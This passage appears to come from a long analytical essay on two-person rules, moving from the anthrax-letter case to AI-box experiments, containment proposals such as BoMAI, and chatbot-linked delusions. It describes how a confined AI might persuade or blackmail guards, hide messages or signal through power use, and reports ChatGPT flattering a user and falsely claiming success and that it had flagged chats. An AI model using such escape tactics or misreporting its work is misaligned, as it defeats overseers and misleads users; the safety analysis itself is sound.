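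The scientific evidence linked the spores to a flask, labeled RMR-1029, for which Ivins was responsible. The letters contained several unusual genetic variants of the bacterium, and the FBI searched for the same variants in samples of the strain from many laboratories. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2011. It agreed that the genetic findings were consistent with the flask as a source but judged the link less conclusive than the Justice Department had stated. Someone would have had to grow more bacteria from the flask's contents to produce the spores in the letters. The council concluded that no one could determine where the spores had come from using the scientific evidence alone.

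The council also found no scientific basis for estimating how long the sender had needed to prepare the spores, and thought it could have taken from a few days to several months. The science therefore cannot show that Ivins's extra night hours matched the time needed. The council reviewed only the science and took no position on his guilt. The Justice Department's case against him also relied on his emails and behavior.

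The anthrax case supports a two-person rule less strongly than it first appears to. If Ivins prepared the spores, as the FBI concluded, a rule against working alone at night would have removed his best opportunity to do so unseen. The same rule might have cleared him if he was innocent. But it would not have stopped an attacker from taking a little material during the day and growing it somewhere else.

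### The argument over a rule for every pathogen laboratory

The FBI's conclusion about Ivins turned attention from outsiders to the scientists who already had access. Since soon after the letters, the government had been checking the backgrounds of people who worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most closely. In 2009 two advisory bodies considered whether it should do more.

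The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the federal government, reported in May. It decided that a formal national reliability program like the one for nuclear weapons was unnecessary at that time, and preferred to strengthen institutions' existing practices. The National Research Council reported a few months later and put much of its emphasis on a culture of trust and responsibility, in which scientists watch out for one another and raise concerns early. The council was also skeptical of counting vials to detect theft, because microbes multiply.

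When someone steals gold or part of a warhead, something is missing afterward. But a scientist could remove a trace of bacteria too small to see and grow more elsewhere, and the original flask would look the same. Under the two-person rule, a partner would have to notice a movement lasting perhaps a second. Model weights present a similar problem because copying them leaves the original in place, although a computer can at least record and limit what leaves the system.

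The case for a mandatory rule is stronger for longer operations. Growing, concentrating and drying a large quantity of spores takes equipment and time, and a colleague who knows the work would almost certainly ask about it. The rule would also discourage someone who was only considering a theft. A colleague who sees a person regularly may also notice a decline in their state of mind that an occasional background check would miss.

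One objection is that every task would need two people with the right training and clearance, even a ten-minute visit at midnight to check on an animal. A large military institute may be able to arrange this, but a small university group might have to give up some experiments. Staff under that pressure may start treating the second person as a formality, for instance by asking whoever is free to stand in the room.

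Safety is another problem, because the second person may also become infected. Containment rooms are often cramped, and people in them work with needles, glass and sometimes animals. Someone with no task of their own can get in the way. The Los Alamos guard's exposure shows that the risk to a companion is real, and it is hardest to justify when the companion cannot help with the work or stop it.

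A two-person rule can also give managers false assurance. They may relax other controls because nobody works alone, even when the partner is busy, deferential or a close friend. Slotin's colleagues were as qualified as such a rule could reasonably require, but they had no clear duty to interrupt him.

Cameras avoid some of these difficulties. They take up little space, cannot catch an infection and keep a record for investigators. One person outside can watch several rooms, and knowing about the recording may deter a thief. But a camera cannot drag anyone to the safety shower, and it can show a tube but not what is in it. If nobody looks at the footage until something has gone wrong, it gives no one a chance to intervene. A laboratory might therefore use cameras against theft and keep a human partner for the work most likely to need a rescue. An AI company's chat transcripts also give no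 one a chance to intervene if nobody reads them in time.

The Army has been stricter than the civilian authorities. Its "biological surety" program borrows from its management of nuclear and chemical weapons, and includes reliability screening for people who work with dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters, Ivins's institute also introduced a rule against working alone in its containment suites. The Army could do this more easily than most employers because it already ran such programs and its staff were used to them.

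Civilian regulators chose different controls. Since 2012, the federal rules have placed the most dangerous select agents, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, in a category called Tier 1. Institutions must assess people's suitability before giving them access to these agents and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have at least three physical security barriers and a procedure for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Only people specifically approved by the institution's responsible official or that official's delegate may enter the laboratory outside normal hours.

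The rules have no general requirement for two people. A scientist who wanted to work with anthrax at night would need prior approval, which Ivins did not need, but could then work there alone unless the institution had its own rule against it.

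## One guard and one confined AI: the AI-box experiments and the sealed-room design

Long before AI systems could hold a useful conversation, some people proposed keeping any advanced AI in a "box", a computer whose only link to the outside was a text channel to the people in charge of it, so that it could do no harm unless someone let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that an AI far more intelligent than humans could talk the person at the keyboard into releasing it. When people answered that they could just say no, he offered to play the part of the AI and try to persuade them.

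### How the game works

One player plays the confined AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper lets the AI out before the time is up; otherwise the gatekeeper wins. The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, based on his experience of playing.

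The AI player may lie and use any argument or emotional pressure, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist by using logic, being stubborn or dropping out of character, but must keep talking. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy so that skeptics couldn't read a transcript and decide they would have resisted that particular argument.

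In Yudkowsky's game, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it. It does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The game therefore leaves out much of the danger. The researcher who opened the second server at one in the morning would not have lost, because the researcher thought of it as a way to find a fault.

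The rules also isolate the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release the AI and may not talk to friends during the game. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to respond to imaginary advice from friends, but may not make it persuade an imaginary committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can reply that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test of the AI's claims.

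The gatekeeper cannot sleep on the decision, get a second opinion or consult independent evidence. These rules suit Yudkowsky's aim of testing whether one person's resolve is enough, but they make the game a poor model of a guard with a colleague. One reader of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, said he would probably respond to a real AI's proposal by thinking it over for a night and asking some other smart people.

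### Wins and losses

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and Yudkowsky was to pay him $10 if he kept the AI in. David McFadzean played in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he recalls checking that they could afford to lose the money and then playing three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose".

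The larger stakes may explain Yudkowsky's losses. The gatekeeper who gave in during the third game later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money and had mainly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. But five games are too few to tell whether the stakes mattered. If they made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, Yudkowsky would still have had a 30% chance of winning both low-stakes games.

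Other people who played the AI have had mixed results. *AI Boxing*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times and won often but not always. Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him.

In 2013 a player called Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI, won a later one against the gatekeeper SoundLogic, and then lost two more. He also won once as the gatekeeper. A third person read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage says that gatekeepers should win by default and that wins for the AI are the exception.

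SoundLogic's later comments are more informative than the result. Asked whether he stood by the release, he first said he was not sure and would be more interested in how he felt in a week. After more thought, he said he did not stand by it. His willingness to release the AI had lasted "quite a while", so it was not a momentary lapse. A rule delaying any release until the next day might have kept this AI in its box, even without a second guard.

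*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who had been certain of winning. The opponent was a housemate who knew the gatekeeper well and typed from another room. They played for no money, and the gatekeeper gave in after about four hours, well past the two-hour minimum.

### What a few secret games can show

The games refuted some players' belief that nobody could talk them into releasing the AI, since those players gave in to an ordinary human within hours. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who favored boxing and could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them.

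The AI-box experiments provide very little information about how often a guard would give in. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95% even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, but they were volunteers. Those who offered the larger stakes struck Yudkowsky as curious rather than truly convinced that they could resist a superhuman AI. Several people who read about the housemate's game mentioned that they had won easily as gatekeepers, and one of them suspected that such wins mostly go unreported because nobody finds them interesting.

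Skeptics also point out that the gatekeeper knows no dangerous AI will get loose, and that letting a friend win a game is very different from releasing something that might kill people. The losing gatekeeper replied that the AI player is also handicapped, because it has only human intelligence and a few hours, while a real guard might face a far more capable system for eight hours a day. Both points are fair, and nobody knows how far they cancel out. Researchers have since measured how persuasive actual AI models are, which avoids some of the guesswork.

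The secrecy is harder to defend because, without a transcript, an outsider cannot rule out that the gatekeeper took a bribe or gave in to make people worry more about AI. The losing gatekeeper supported the secrecy because the conversation included private matters that would not have come up in public. One reader suggested that a trusted third person read the log and answer only a few questions, such as whether there had been a bribe. The computer scientist Hal Finney had earlier suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was.

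### Adding more guards

Yudkowsky listed several variants for others to try. In one, the AI has to persuade every member of a committee of gatekeepers, or a majority of them. In another, each gatekeeper can physically release the AI but is allowed to do so only if all agree. The AI may talk to any of them in secret, and that person may tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. Yudkowsky said he lacked the time to run these games, and all the games described above had a single gatekeeper.

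The probability of release depends on how many guards must agree to it. Suppose that each guard would give in with probability *p*, independently of the others. If release requires both of two guards, the probability is *p*². If it requires two of three guards, the probability is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If either of two guards can open the box alone, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)². The table uses two values of *p*: 60%, which was Yudkowsky's success rate, and a more optimistic 20%.

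| Who has to give in | Chance of release if each guard yields 60% of the time | Chance of release if each guard yields 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The only guard | 60% | 20% |
| Both of two guards | 36% | 4% |
| At least two of three guards | 65% | 10% |
| Either one of two guards | 84% | 36% |

Adding a second guard helps if both must agree to open the box, and it helps most when each guard is already hard to persuade. If either guard can open the box alone, adding the second makes the AI's release more likely. Majority voting is worse than a single guard whenever each guard is more likely than not to give in.

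The assumption that two guards decide independently is optimistic. If the arguments that work on one guard also work on the other, two guards will give in almost as often as one. The first to give in may also start arguing for release, and the other will probably trust a colleague more than the AI. Two people in pair prompting would not decide independently either.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gives another reason for doubt in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He expects an advanced AI to work like a committee of very persuasive people, because developers can copy a trained system and network the copies together. Human groups share information slowly and have internal rivalries, so on this view a committee of guards gives a sufficiently capable AI more weaknesses to exploit. However, Armstrong is reasoning about systems well beyond human ability, and his argument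 is much weaker for an AI that is about as persuasive as a good salesman.

Someone who read about the housemate's game pointed out that prisoners talk to their guards every day and very rarely talk their way out. Another reader replied with examples of escapes, but in the ones he described, prisoners got away from an escort or broke out of a jail. Prison guards work in shifts alongside colleagues, and usually none has the authority to free anyone. Prisons are therefore some evidence that ordinary institutions can resist human persuasion by not letting one person decide whether to release someone.

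### Release in stages

The same discussion produced a proposal modeled on fire safety. Builders divide large buildings into concrete compartments, and cities leave gaps between buildings, so that a fire in one room does not burn down the city. The proposal is to expect that careless people will occasionally let an AI system out, and to put further barriers around every powerful computer it could use. A system that persuaded one guard would then get only as far as the next barrier, where other people are in charge.

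One objection was that an escaped AI gives no visible sign, so it might leave the first compartment without anyone noticing. The proposer answered that operators can check whether their computers are still running the software they ordered, provided that the AI cannot tamper with the checking tool.

Another reader thought the whole picture was out of date, because companies connect their models to the internet and to people's email almost at once to earn money from them. But companies still test a new model before releasing it, and as part of the testing, staff read what the model writes and decide whether to approve it. The same reader thought that many of these employees wrongly believe nobody could persuade them to approve a model they should reject. Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, though, these employees can ask a colleague.

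### Making the guard matter less

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined at length the "Oracle AI", a confined system that only answers questions. In a shorter paper that summarizes many of their methods, Armstrong warns against picking "the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find" and hoping for the best. Most of the safeguards in that paper apply to the AI or its communication channel and would help a lone guard as much as a group.

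One safeguard is to restrict the system to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This makes it hard for the system to build an emotional appeal, but over many questions it could still pass on a hidden message or steer people through its choice of answers. Developers could also reset the system after each run so that it could not pursue a plan over several conversations.

Another safeguard gives the guard evidence that does not come from the AI. People would ask only questions that they could answer themselves with enough time, then pick some of the answers at random and check them thoroughly. They have to pick after the AI has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the questions they check. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all proved correct, the true rate of wrong answers would very probably be below 0.3%. But a hostile system might need only one wrong answer at the right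 moment, and people would most want to ask it questions they cannot answer themselves.

Armstrong also applies a version of the two-person rule to the AIs themselves. Developers would put the same question to several different AIs that could not communicate. A lie would succeed only if all of them happened to tell the same one. As with human guards, this works only if the AIs are different enough not to fail in the same way.

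Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also treats human gatekeepers as a weak point. It discusses "tripwires", automatic monitors that shut a system down when it shows signs of dangerous behavior. An AI could still persuade the people who respond to a tripwire's alarms, even though it cannot persuade the tripwire itself.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, considered how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. They left developers to decide who may talk to it, but thought the decision should depend on how intelligent it might be. They thought that past some level nobody should have a two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and that past a higher level people should be careful even about reading its logs. They also suggested exercises in which a security researcher takes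 the AI's place inside the container and tries to get out. Unlike Yudkowsky's game, these could test the technical barriers as well as the people.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same three writers, says that very few people need to deal directly with the system, so a company can screen and train them carefully, which is impossible for a whole workforce. But those few people would face "extremely clever trickery". Careful screening did not stop the missile officers at Malmstrom from keeping quiet about one another's cheating.

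Other employees are a risk even if they never talk to the system. Someone might release it on purpose for ideological reasons. A message hidden in an image might reach a person who does not realize that plugging in a cable could be dangerous. Developers might start ignoring tripwires after too many false alarms.

Babcock and colleagues also recommend live supervision from outside that doesn't depend on any one supervisor and that the company tests with varied drills. This comes closer to a two-person rule than anything in Yudkowsky's game. A supervisor who watches but never talks to the system is harder for it to influence than a second guard in the conversation. The drills need variety because supervisors who see the same staged incident every month will learn to recognize that incident rather than signs of real danger.

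Babcock and colleagues listed this supervision among their "medium" measures, which add a modest burden but do not severely hamper the research. "Heavy" measures, such as allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, give better protection, but they doubted that a company racing competitors would accept them. They offered little on persuasion itself, writing that the box games had given some idea of what an AI might try, but that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or looked at how an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

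### A room in which persuading the guard gains nothing

All these measures are meant to keep people from releasing the AI. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead proposes a setting in which the AI would gain nothing from being released.

Their system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), learns by reinforcement, choosing its actions to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. It works in episodes, and "myopic" means that it considers only the reward in the current one. In an episode of *m* steps, it tries to maximize the expected value of the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ.

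An operator sits with the computer in a sealed room with one door. At each step BoMAI prints a short text on the screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by recording a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit prevents an episode from lasting forever. The next episode starts only when an operator enters and begins it, and the door locks again.

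Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator has been giving a reward of 0.5 at each step. If BoMAI talks the operator into opening the door after step 40, the episode ends and BoMAI finishes with a total reward of 20 instead of the 50 it could have expected. Nothing that happens outside the room can make up the difference.

The design therefore does not rely on the operator's willpower. Even if the operator walked out completely devoted to BoMAI, that devotion would be no use to a system whose objective counts only rewards recorded before the operator left. The paper states, "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". The operator is there to judge work that a program cannot score, such as a proposed research agenda. A second operator would not change this part of the argument.

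BoMAI still has a reason to influence the operator inside the room, because the operator hands out the reward and a convincing wrong answer earns as much as a right one. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely work on this problem by trial and error. If an answer turned out to be faulty, a team of operators could go in with a better understanding of the problem and hear a new proposal. In the next episode, they would ask BoMAI for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Cohen and colleagues call for several operators only in this case, and their job is to judge the answers.

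They worry more about blackmail, in which BoMAI demands a high reward and threatens to cause damage outside. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But they acknowledge that an operator could serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it, and that operator would not know which actions to avoid. An operator who never used BoMAI's answers would have no reason to ask for them.

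### What the sealed room requires

The argument about incentives works only if BoMAI has the right beliefs about where its reward comes from. It has to learn these from experience, and it could learn something slightly different. It might conclude that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell, rather than what the operator typed. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world despite the sealed door, and could try to trick the operator into starting a process there that would later change the cell.

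Cohen and colleagues address this in how BoMAI chooses among models of the world. A model that tracks events outside the room during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens. BoMAI therefore multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each additional memory cell the model needs during an episode. If β is one half, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

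They use this to prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. They offer some evidence that agents use more memory when playing larger games, which supports the general idea but does not prove the assumption.

The result holds only eventually. For the early period, the paper gives only an informal argument that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knew enough about the outside to make plans there. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, keeps the room and the rule about the door.

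The room also has to be perfectly sealed. Cohen and colleagues propose a design that blocks every known way for information to cross space, but critics of boxing worry about ways that are still unknown. Two years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had pointed out that a system might send signals by changing how much power its computer uses, and that there were presumably other channels nobody had thought of yet. Writers had also speculated that an AI could turn ordinary hardware into a radio.

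Such a leak would do more damage here than in an ordinary box. If BoMAI could reach the outside during an episode, it might get someone there to interfere with its reward before the episode ended, which would give it a reason to seek power over the outside world. The proof would also fail, because it relies on harmful models of the world needing more memory than the true one, and with a leak the true model would itself be harmful. The likelihood of an undiscovered channel depends on the system's capabilities, which its developers would still be trying to determine.

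The sealed room is also incompatible with the outside supervision that Babcock and colleagues recommend. A camera would carry information out of the room, and BoMAI could then affect the outside world during the episode through a supervisor who reacted to the footage. A colleague checking on the operator through a window would create the same problem. A second person assigned to look after the operator would therefore have to be sealed in the room too.

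## People drawn in by chatbots, and what the people around them did

Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, who knew they were playing, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, and Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Canada, talked to real chatbots. Both came to believe things that changed how they acted outside the conversation. A collaborator took part in Lemoine's conversations, and Brooks's friends followed his through text messages.

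### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organization, began testing LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, in the fall of 2021. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), his task was to find out whether it showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. When he asked about religion, LaMDA's replies touched on its own rights and personhood, and he asked more about them. One exchange changed his mind about Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this would mean harming or disobeying people.

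*Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is an interview that Lemoine and an unnamed Google collaborator conducted with LaMDA. They joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts for readability, marking where they did so, but left LaMDA's replies unchanged. Lemoine said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed, and the collaborator then asked about the nature of its consciousness. Both questions assumed that LaMDA was sentient, which the interview was supposed to investigate. A skeptical partner might have opened a new session and asked LaMDA to explain why it was not sentient, to see whether it agreed just as readily.

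The collaborator also helped Lemoine gather evidence for Google's managers. In a confidential version of the interview, the two wrote of LaMDA's sentience, "We can't answer that question definitively at this point". Lemoine's later public statements were much firmer. Perhaps the collaborator had insisted on the caution, but the published record doesn't show who wrote that sentence, whether the two ever disagreed, or what the collaborator concluded. The collaborator was a co-author, and co-authors usually try to strengthen a case. There is no sign that anyone had asked them to act as a safeguard, so it would be unfair to say they failed as one.

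Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that most AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong. The interview could not settle the matter, because a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing will write fluently in the first person about feelings whether or not it has any. Google said it had found no evidence of sentience and a lot of evidence against it.

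Lemoine wrote in a blog post, quoted by Dazed, that his managers "literally laughed in my face." He then took the matter outside the company. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's treatment of LaMDA and hired a lawyer to defend its right to exist. Lemoine disputed the part about the lawyer, saying that LaMDA asked for an attorney and he only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google put him on leave in June 2022 for breaking confidentiality and fired him the following month.

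Lemoine's own version is more worrying for security. A tester with legitimate access received a request from the system he was testing, thought it was reasonable, and brought in someone from outside the company to carry it out. He closely resembles the employee in Dassanayake and colleagues' example who acts from conscience, except that nothing suggests LaMDA was pursuing a plan.

The managers had not spent months talking with LaMDA, as the tester had, and they did not come to agree with him. Their disagreement kept his judgment from becoming the company's, but he still considered LaMDA sentient when Futurism interviewed him later. Ridicule may have made him more willing to go to outsiders. A company that wants its testers to report such concerns internally needs someone who will examine each one patiently, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

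### Allan Brooks and the mathematical discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. Over 21 days, Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT generated more than a million. The New York Times later analyzed the conversation in an article, which DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints.

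Early on, Brooks remarked that physicists seemed to be using a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, read the transcript and identified this as the point where the replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering. Soon ChatGPT was describing his ideas as revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was doubtful. At midnight, eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

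ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to use Brooks's theory to break standard encryption. They made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway, and Brooks did not know enough to notice. He now believed he had to prevent a disaster, so he sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. One mathematician at an American agency replied and asked for proof. ChatGPT attributed everyone else's silence to the seriousness of the findings and suggested that a security agency was probably watching Brooks.

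Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full transcript. According to Fortune (2025), he found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. Brooks therefore had reason to think people at the company knew what was happening, but nobody there was checking the conversations.

Early on, Brooks sent a screenshot to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who replied, "You might be onto something!" Louis and several other friends were soon caught up in the story. ChatGPT wrote business plans that included jobs for them, and Louis admitted he was a little jealous. When Brooks sent him a picture of a force-field vest that would stop bullets, Louis was enthusiastic.

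The friends were worried too. Brooks was skipping meals and sleeping little, and Louis could see that the obsession was unhealthy. But Louis found it as exciting as a television series, with a new threat or invention every day. He could judge the mathematics no better than Brooks could, and he saw mainly what Brooks chose to send him. The same replies had convinced both men, which is a small example of common-cause failure. Then Brooks began to fear surveillance and told Louis to forget everything and not mention it to anyone. This cut off a friend who might still have come to doubt the replies.

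Late in May, still puzzled that no expert had answered, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether his supposed discoveries might be a hallucination. It replied that the work was sound. He then described the discoveries to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that a language model can generate convincing but false stories. Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long argument it conceded that the discoveries were not real.

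Gemini could make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the transcript and had each write the next reply. Whichever excerpt they were given, both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. In one excerpt, Brooks said he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, and both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, so even a short stretch of the earlier conversation was enough to draw this response. When Brooks himself consulted Gemini, it had only his summary, which presented all the implausible claims at once.

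Weeks of silence from experts had already made Brooks doubtful, which probably helped. He might have dismissed the same verdict two weeks earlier. Professionals disagree about his condition. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

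### How often this happens, and to whom

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbots contribute to delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases, and it cites at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. These cases involve people who came forward, or whose families did. A review of a large set of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but psychiatrists may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

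OpenAI can search its users' conversations with ChatGPT, and in October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of the chatbot's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not separate people the chatbot made worse from people who would have been ill anyway. Adler, whose warning Santa Clara University quotes, has pointed out that AI companies are more likely to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

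The largest set of individual accounts comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of them clearly involved delusions. About half of those 102 accounts described the chatbot validating the belief, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious. The median length of chatbot use, where reported, was 12 months, so Brooks's three weeks were unusually fast, although he too had used ChatGPT for years before the trouble began.

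Social isolation appears in 57% of the reports and the breakdown of a relationship in a third. The rate for isolation was 54 percentage points higher in reports by relatives and others than in reports by users. Some of that gap may exist because the relatives' form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from other people. Affected people may also not notice how far they have withdrawn, or may not consider it a harm. This is a practical reason for a buddy rule not to rely on operators to report their own condition.

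The reports can't show whether the isolation or the heavy use came first. Companionship was the most common reason people gave for using a chatbot, so some were probably already lonely. In other cases the chatbot's replies drove people apart. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a man whose mother said a chatbot had portrayed his parents as dangerous and advised him to stop his medication, and another adult whom a chatbot encouraged to cut off the people who were helping them.

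Morrin and colleagues stress that their sample was self-selected and that nobody verified the accounts. The sample is also weak evidence about trained laboratory staff. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, many of the users wanted comfort or company, and few can have known how readily chatbots flatter. A tester at an AI company knows this and usually has colleagues nearby. But testers may spend longer with a model than almost anyone else, and Lemoine, despite his job, formed a strong conviction that his colleagues thought baseless.

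Knowing that a chatbot might flatter them may not be enough to protect people from false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots* uses a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A chatbot that favours replies agreeing with the user could still lead this user to great confidence in a false belief. The danger was smaller, but still present, when the user knew the chatbot might be flattering. The same was true when the chatbot could state only truths, because it could choose which ones to mention. These users were simulated, and real people can stop and ask someone else.

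### A belief shared between a person and a chatbot

Psychiatrists have long used the term *folie à deux*, "madness of two", for a delusion that two close companions share. In the classic description, one is psychotic and the other picks up the belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposed that something similar can happen with a chatbot. The user expresses a suspicion or a grand idea, and the chatbot adapts to it and affirms it. This makes the user more confident, and their more confident messages push the chatbot's replies further in the same direction.

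Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how earlier messages changed the odds that the next one would. For a message from the user, the calculation has the form

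log-odds of a delusional message = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the user's baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each new delusional message raises one of these totals, which then fades at a steady rate. The weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ measure how much each total counts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

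The chatbot's earlier messages helped to predict what the user wrote next, and the calculation fitted the logs significantly worse without them. This would not be so if chatbots merely echoed their users. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, whose effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest in total. Once it had produced delusional messages, it tended to produce more, and on average the earlier ones roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. The effect of a single message fell by half after about two and a half of the chatbot's turns.

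The logs cannot prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. A new topic might lead both the user and the chatbot to write strange things without either influencing the other. The labels are also rough. When the program marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of human raters agreed only two-thirds of the time. An experiment would give a clearer answer, but researchers cannot ethically try to induce delusions in people.

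*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, arguing that it attributes madness to a machine and that the two current diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate disorder. *Speaking to No One* (2026) keeps the term but drops the idea that the chatbot believes anything. In its account, the similarity is that the pair withdraws from people who might correct the belief. This version of the comparison is easier to defend and more useful for designing a two-person rule. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* explains that shared delusions between people often end only when someone separates the two.

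### Flattery without a plan

The chatbots in these cases could have drawn people in without any intent to deceive them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that praise them. In April 2025, the month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. Chatbots also produce likely continuations of a conversation, so after a hundred messages about a world-changing discovery, a chatbot is more likely to write more about the discovery than to advise the user to sleep.

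Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied logs from 19 users and found flattery in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, using a broad definition that included summarizing what the user had said, which a good listener also does. A more telling finding is that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation, and people already attached to a chatbot would both write such messages and keep talking.

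A misaligned system trying to win over an operator could use the same methods deliberately. It would probably be harder to catch, because it could keep its claims modest, stop when the operator became suspicious, and prepare answers to a colleague's likely objections. ChatGPT's claims to Brooks, by contrast, grew so extravagant that a stranger could reject them immediately. The accidental cases show that ordinary conversation can change what people believe and do, but they provide little evidence of how well a check would work against a system that anticipated it.

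### Why it helps to come in fresh

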